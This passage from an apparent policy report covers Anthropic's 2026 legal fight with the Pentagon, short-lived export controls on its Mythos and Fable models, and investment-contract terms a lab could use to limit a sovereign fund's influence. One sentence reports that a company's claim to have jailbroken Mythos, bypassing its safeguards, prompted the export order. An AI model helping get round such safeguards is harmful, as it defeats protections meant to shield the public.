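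Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

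| Government action | Date (2026) | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | February 27 | Unlawful, according to Lin's August ruling |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | February 27 | Unlawful, according to the same ruling |
| Designation under the 2010 law | March 3 | Unlawful, according to the same ruling |
| Designation under the 2018 law | March 3 | In force; rehearing request undecided on November 20 |
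| Export controls on two Anthropic models | June 12 | Withdrawn on June 30 |

The surviving designation restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Hegseth announced a much broader restriction in February.

### Eighteen days of export controls

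On June 12, the Commerce Department, which also licenses chips for the Gulf, acted against Anthropic over a different matter. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its new Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

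Lutnick justified the order by saying that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald. Another company's claim to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, prompted the order, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to, S&P Global reports.

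Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday, and on June 30 Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). The department could still send another such letter without warning. A Harvard Law Review essay also points out that it is unsettled whether an AI company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's question, and the withdrawal of the controls did not resolve this.

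The stated reason for the June order had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance, and officials may have been alarmed by the jailbreak. The government had also wanted Anthropic to allow more uses in February, whereas in June it wanted fewer people to have access. Anthropic accepted part of the principle behind the June order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts" (EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

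### The costs and the concessions

Anthropic told the California court that the February measures, if they stood in full, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent. It said they would also reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had asked about the dispute, and investors had also raised concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had already switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

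These estimates come from a company that had to prove harm to win, and Lin's injunction prevented most of the loss. The government replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen, which was true, and it kept rising up to the November listing.

Anthropic's main concession was to give up most of its restrictions before the deadline. It seems to have offered some flexibility on the last two as well. According to Michael, its leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. In his memo, Michael then criticized this offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Any lab that offers case-by-case exceptions to soften a limit can expect the same complaint, because commanders cannot plan an operation that depends on getting a company's approval by phone.

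After the designation, Anthropic kept exchanging contract drafts with Michael. From April it also gave government agencies access to Mythos to help them find weaknesses in their software, and it did not charge national security customers. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was among those that began using it. This may have earned Anthropic some goodwill, though it also gave the model to private organisations for the same purpose. There is no public evidence that Anthropic relaxed either limit.

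### Who should set military limits?

Trump and Hegseth mainly objected to a company deciding what the military may do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over operations, and wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

This is a serious argument, despite the insults. Voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but the public can't remove Amodei. If every supplier set its own limits, the rules for using force would depend partly on which company won the contract. Commanders also need to know that a tool will still be available halfway through a war.

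Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but argued that a supplier may still decline to sell for a particular purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. This is a fairly good answer to the charge that Anthropic sought a veto, since the Pentagon could have switched vendors without punishing anyone.

But the argument from democracy applies differently to the two limits. The limit on weapons was largely a manufacturer's warning that its product would fail at the task, and a government's democratic mandate has no bearing on whether that warning is correct. The limit on surveillance rested on a judgement that the law is too weak, which Congress would normally make. However, deferring to the executive is most uncomfortable on mass surveillance, because the people under surveillance are the voters who are supposed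 to hold it to account.

### What protected Anthropic

The courts helped Anthropic most against the widest penalties. Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors most threatened Anthropic's wider business, and Lin suspended both within four weeks. The courts have not yet reversed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law. Lutnick ended the June order by letter before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

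Anthropic's other revenue probably mattered about as much. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, or about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's annualized sales by May. A lab that earned most of its money from the military would have found it far harder to refuse and wait months for a ruling.

The effect of public support is harder to judge. Anthropic lost in Washington even though former military officers, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting it, and the docket lists only one outside brief for the government. But in California, Lin cited briefs from trade associations and from 38 people working in AI as evidence that the penalties were frightening others in the industry.

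Amodei made the decision to refuse, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic's trust played a part. Anthropic announced the trust's board majority, and created the founders' controlling share, only after the refusal. The company's structure may have helped indirectly, if Amodei felt safe from dismissal by investors, but that is a guess. In this case Anthropic's independence depended on a chief executive willing to say no, and a different chief executive with the same trust might have signed.

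A sovereign investor could not have done most of what the government did. MGX cannot order federal agencies to drop a lab, frighten its customers with a security label or take its models offline by letter. But Anthropic would have had less protection against MGX. The First Amendment restrains the American government but not shareholders, so a lab would normally have no case if a fund skipped a round because it disliked a safety decision. Trump and Hegseth also published their motives on social media, which gave Lin some of her best evidence of retaliation. An investor has no reason to publish its motives.

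A golden share covering military use would have strengthened the government's position too. The government could have gone to court to enforce an agreement Anthropic had signed, instead of calling the company a security risk.

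## Terms a lab can write into a sovereign investment

Suppose a Gulf state fund offers $5 billion to a private lab that is raising $20 billion and will be worth $500 billion afterwards. The fund would own 1 percent of the lab but supply a quarter of the round. OpenAI's autumn round had a larger imbalance of this kind. The lab's lawyers would probably start with the *Model Legal Documents* of the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), which represents American venture investors. These templates include many optional clauses for the parties to adapt or delete, and labs' real agreements with state funds may look quite different.

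### What the fund would learn

NVCA's *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025) entitles "major investors", those above a shareholding that the parties choose, to annual accounts within 180 days, quarterly accounts within 45 days and a quarterly breakdown of the company's shares. They also receive the approved budget for the coming year, broken down by month, and a business plan. A government would learn little about models from the accounts, but the budget could reveal when the lab expects to release one, and a revised budget could reveal a delay. The lab could supply past results and yearly totals instead of the monthly budget.

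Major investors may also visit the company and discuss its affairs with its officers. The lab can refuse to disclose trade secrets and other confidential information, but an officer hoping for the fund's next investment may find it awkward to refuse. Limiting these conversations to finance staff would help.

An optional NVCA clause denies foreign investors "material non-public technical information", as CFIUS defines it. That definition probably doesn't cover a list of the systems a model can break into. NVCA acknowledges that the definition can be unclear and suggests limiting a foreign investor to financial information. That limit is better for a lab, especially if the clause also expressly excludes test results and release plans.

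The confidentiality clause suits a venture firm much better than a state fund. It lets an investor share information with its affiliates and stockholders in the ordinary course of business, as long as it tells them to keep it confidential. A state fund's stockholder is the state, so its government could read the lab's papers without a breach of contract. The clause also permits disclosure required by law, and the fund's government makes the law. A stricter clause would name the people at the fund who may read the papers and remove the permission to share them with affiliates. It could also let the lab stop supplying information as soon as the fund received an order to disclose it, though it could not make the fund disobey its government.

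Board observers would learn the most, because they get the directors' papers. The template gives a named investor an observer for as long as it holds an agreed number of shares. The company can exclude the observer to protect trade secrets or highly confidential information, but if it did so whenever the board discussed a withheld model, the fund would know that something was going on. According to NVCA, companies frequently use a side letter to deny the foreign investor an observer, whatever the other documents say. A lab should extend that exclusion to board committees and informal advisory roles.

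NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020) has an optional paragraph that denies an investor control, board or observer rights, and technical information. But that paragraph covers only rights the investor would get "solely by reason of" signing the letter, so a second letter could grant them.

### What the fund could block

Consent rights usually appear in the company's charter. NVCA's *Certificate of Incorporation* requires a company to get approval from a chosen percentage of its preferred stock before it can merge, dissolve, change its charter or issue certain new shares. The list does not include decisions about AI models. But a lab that wanted to write a safety committee's powers into its charter might need its investors' permission, unless it adopted the optional wording that limits this veto to changes that harm the preferred stock.

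A fund with 1 percent of the company would normally have little influence over such a vote. However, Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* explains that the list of consent rights tends to grow as a company raises more money, and that some companies divide those rights among different series of preferred stock. If the $20 billion round had its own series, with a separate vote that required 80 percent approval, the fund could block a decision alone with its quarter of the series. The lab can prevent this by having all preferred stock vote together. It could also exclude state investors' shares from the count, as the investors' agreement already does with shares held by sanctioned parties.

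If a contract voids acts taken without an investor's consent, a lab that sold shares without that consent could find the sale invalid, even if it badly needed the money. In 2010 a Delaware court declined to cancel notes that a company had issued without an investor's consent, partly because cancelling them might have made the company insolvent. NVCA now offers a clause that makes such an act void from the start, and Delaware courts have since declined to weigh the harm of cancellation when a contract includes this wording.

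Vetoes can also appear in private contracts. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What's Next* (2024) describes a 2024 case in which a Delaware court struck down parts of an agreement between the investment bank Moelis and its founder because they unlawfully constrained the board. Delaware then amended its law to permit such agreements. A lab could now promise a fund a veto in a contract the public would never see, whereas anyone can order a copy of a Delaware company's charter.

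Preferred stock normally votes as if it had been converted into common stock, so the fund would have about 1 percent of the votes. Non-voting shares would change little at that size, but they would be more useful if the fund kept buying.

### How the stake could grow or change hands

The template gives major investors a right to buy into later rounds in proportion to their holdings. If the lab later raised $30 billion, a fund with 1 percent could buy $300 million of it. Investors who buy their full allocation can also divide up whatever the other major investors decline. Suppose major investors own half the lab, and only the fund and one other investor, with 4 percent, take part. They would first buy $1.5 billion between them, and could then divide the $13.5 billion that the others declined. The fund's fifth of that would bring its total to $3 billion. Its allocation would grow tenfold because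 other investors had lost confidence, which is when the lab would be most anxious to please it. A lab could deny state investors the right to buy these declined shares.

According to NVCA, companies often waive these rights and negotiate the allocations, but holding the rights strengthens an investor's bargaining position. The rights also don't require the fund to invest, so they don't help a lab that fears it won't.

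An optional clause bars foreign investors from holding more than 10 percent of the votes without the board's approval. NVCA's *Right of First Refusal and Co-Sale Agreement* (2026) has a similar limit of 9.9 percent. Both are meant to keep a deal out of CFIUS's reach, and neither would restrain this fund, because 10 percent of the lab would cost $50 billion. The limits also don't cover non-voting shares and apply to each investor separately, so three funds owned by one state could together hold almost 30 percent of the votes. A better limit for a large lab might be 2 percent of all its shares, counting everything the state owns or directs.

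The lab would have to specify that companies owned by the same state count as affiliates. The template defines affiliates as "persons" under common control, but another definition refers to "a Person or government", which suggests that a government is not a person. A fund could therefore argue that two such companies are not affiliates.

By default, investors are largely free to resell their shares. Founders must offer theirs to the company and then to existing investors before selling to an outsider, but investors have no such duty. Investors can also transfer their contractual rights to an affiliate if they notify the company. NVCA says that investors sometimes accept the founders' restrictions so that they can control who else becomes a shareholder, though it notes in its charter template that many venture investors refuse them. For a state fund, the lab could require board approval of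 any transfer, including a sale of the company that holds the shares. An optional clause already treats a change in the ownership of a founder's holding company as a transfer. Without such a rule, a government could move its stake from a savings fund to a national AI company without selling any shares in the lab.

These limits normally end when the company lists on the stock market, after which a state can buy shares like anyone else.

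### Delaware's right to inspect records

Shareholders of a Delaware company also have a right to inspect its "books and records" for a proper purpose, under Section 220 of the state's corporate law. Proper purposes include valuing their shares and investigating wrongdoing that they have a credible basis to suspect. Curiosity and mere disagreement with the board do not qualify, according to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025). A fund could not use this right just because it disliked a delay, but it might succeed if it had evidence that the directors had breached their duties.

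Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Courts had sometimes ordered companies to hand over directors' emails and text messages, as they did in a 2019 case against the software company Palantir. The law now limits shareholders to a fixed list of records unless they meet a higher standard, according to Wyrick Robbins' *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law*. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) questions whether an exception for "compelling need" will undo the change. The new rules apply only to demands made after February 17, 2025 (Mayer Brown, 2025), so they would cover any request about a lab's decisions in 2026.

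The list still includes minutes of board and committee meetings and the papers directors received before acting. If a lab's board voted to withhold a model, those papers might describe what the model could do. Keeping fewer records would be a poor way to avoid disclosure, because Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) says the amendments protect companies with thorough board documentation. The lab can instead demand confidentiality and remove passages unrelated to the shareholder's purpose.

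NVCA's investors' agreement has shareholders waive their statutory right to information until the company lists. When it lists, a fund loses its contractual right to information but regains the statutory one. A lab could ask a state fund to extend the waiver for as long as the fund holds the shares, though a court might not enforce the extension.

### Terms aimed at safety

The templates don't deal with decisions to withhold a model, so a lab would have to write these terms itself.

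A ban on ties would stop the fund from making its investment depend on a data-centre or customer contract. Ending one agreement would not affect the other, and a waiting period of perhaps six months between them would make an informal bargain harder. American banking law similarly forbids banks, in general, from requiring a borrower to buy certain other services to get a loan. Labs have instead combined investment and purchasing in deals with their suppliers. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists investment commitments of up to $5 billion from Microsoft and up to $10 billion from Nvidia in November 2025, alongside Anthropic's $30 billion commitment to buy Microsoft's cloud computing. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) notes that Amazon and Google are both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest revenue counterparties, so a retreat by either would reduce both its funding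 and its revenue.

A cap on any one state's share of a round would make the people raising the money less dependent on the fund. In a $20 billion round, a 10 percent cap would cut the fund's investment from $5 billion to $2 billion. The lab should apply the cap to the cash it receives rather than the amount it hopes to raise, because $2 billion would be a quarter of the money if the round closed at $8 billion.

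The lab could also publish a list of its side letters and state in the investment agreement that no others bind it. The fund then could not enforce a secret promise of technical briefings, though executives might keep the promise anyway.

A log of investor contacts would work better if the fund also had duties under it. The fund would agree to send any question about models, customers or sites in writing to one named officer, so a call to the chief executive about a delayed release would be a breach. Each year, an outside evaluator with access to the models could compare the log with the lab's release decisions. The evaluator would be better able than most trustees to judge whether a safeguard had been ready.

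If new rights for a state investor need the trustees' approval, the agreement should also make unapproved rights void. The agreement could also reduce the fund's rights as the lab's models become more dangerous. NVCA offers similar terms for companies whose products become critical technologies under the CFIUS rules, including an option to remove a foreign investor's rights. A lab could use its own test results to trigger the reduction.

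| Term | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|
| Financial information only; no observer | Yes, American start-ups routinely use such terms with foreign investors |
| Waiver of the right to inspect records | Yes, it is standard wording in the templates |
| Non-voting shares | Yes, Amazon and Google hold them in Anthropic |
| Power to reject a buyer | Yes, Anthropic reportedly used it to exclude Saudi Arabia in 2024 |
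| Limit on one foreign investor's votes | Optional in the templates; adding up all of one state's holdings would be new |
| Log of investor contacts | Foreign-owned defence contractors keep one; no public example at a lab |
| Ban on ties to other contracts | Exists in banking law; no public example at a lab |
| Publication of side letters | Listed companies must publish material contracts; a full list is only a proposal |
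| Cap on one state's share of a round | Only a proposal |
| Approval of investors' rights by trustees | Only a proposal; Anthropic's trust gets advance notice of some other actions |
| Yearly check by an outside evaluator | Only a proposal; outside monitors do similar work under CFIUS agreements |
| Rights that shrink as models become more dangerous | Only a proposal, adapted from an optional clause |

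### Who could waive the terms

Under the template, any party can waive a clause on its own behalf, and the board can lift the limits on foreign investors. A lab short of cash could therefore quickly give up its own protections, and the fund, knowing this, could wait until the lab needed money.

Under the template, nobody can change a provision that names a particular investor without that investor's consent. A lab could make its trust or foundation a party to the agreement and require its consent to change or waive the safety terms, so that executives could not do so alone. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust already have the standing to fill this role. At SpaceX, where Musk controls the votes, an outside evaluator would have to fill it, and Musk would have to agree.

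### Suing a state

Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits in American courts. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 extends this immunity to companies that a state majority-owns, but makes an exception for commercial activity. In a 1992 case about Argentine bonds, the Supreme Court held that a state's act is commercial if it is the type of thing private parties do in a market, whatever the state's motive. Buying shares in a lab is almost certainly commercial under that test. The court held in 2003 that a company qualifies for immunity only if the state owns the majority directly. A subsidiary of a state holding company therefore often has no immunity, and this may be true of MGX, which Mubadala and G42 founded.

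The lab could probably sue the fund for passing on a confidential briefing, but probably not the intelligence service that used it. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that Qatar was immune from a suit by an American businessman who accused it of hacking his emails, because the alleged spying was not commercial activity.

Collecting money from the fund would also be a problem. In one version of the template's disputes clause, both sides waive any claim that their property is immune from seizure, but the alternative version, which uses private arbitration, omits this. In either case, a lab should insist on an explicit waiver of immunity that covers the lawsuit itself and seizure of property before and after judgment.

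Better still, the agreement could give the lab a remedy that doesn't require going to court. If the fund breached the terms, it would lose its information rights and its right to buy into later rounds, and it would have to sue to get them back. Delaware law also treats shares in a Delaware company as located in Delaware, so a court there could reach the fund's stake even if all the fund's other assets were abroad. But no remedy can take back information a government has already read, and the lab would first have to discover the leak.

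### The next round

These terms can only indirectly limit the influence a fund gains from a lab's hope of future funding. A contract can forbid the fund from making its next investment conditional on a model's release, but the fund can decline to invest without giving a reason. A lab could also bar the fund from the next round, which would remove the hope if both sides believed the ban would last. But a lab that needed money would want to lift the ban, and its executives would know that when deciding whether to release a model.

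Raising the money earlier would better protect the lab's independence. If the fund committed $5 billion in two payments, with the second due on a fixed date, it could not threaten to withhold the second without threatening to break its contract. Making that payment depend on revenue targets, like those in Google's deal with Anthropic, would weaken this protection.

### Would strict terms send the money to rivals?

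A lab that insists on all these terms may lose the investment to a competitor that asks for less. If that competitor is also less careful about safety, insisting on them could leave the world worse off. Amodei used a similar argument for taking Gulf money.

The risk that a fund will walk away is a weak objection to limits on information. A fund that only wants a return loses little by giving up technical briefings, and it gains by staying outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. A fund that walks away over these limits probably wanted more than a return. It might then get briefings from a rival lab, so the state would still learn something about frontier models, but not what the more careful lab kept secret.

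The objection is stronger for terms that turn money away. The 10 percent cap would cost the lab in this example $3 billion, or 15 percent of its round. Even if all of it went to OpenAI, it would add only about half a percent to the $600 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing by 2030, which would hardly change the race. But with a cap, a lab in OpenAI's position last autumn, when other investors were cutting their commitments, might have failed to raise enough. The best time to adopt a cap is when several investors are competing to get in, as they were at Anthropic in the spring of 2026.

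Using the same terms at every lab would largely answer the objection. NVCA says its templates set industry norms, and its lawyers revise them about once a year and accept suggestions. The templates already include optional CFIUS clauses that limit foreign investors, but federal law gives both sides a reason to want those limits. No law creates a similar reason for safety terms, and an association of investors is unlikely to add them voluntarily. Labs could agree on terms among themselves, but agreements between competitors about whose money to accept carry antitrust risk. A government could impose the terms on every lab, but it could then also waive them.
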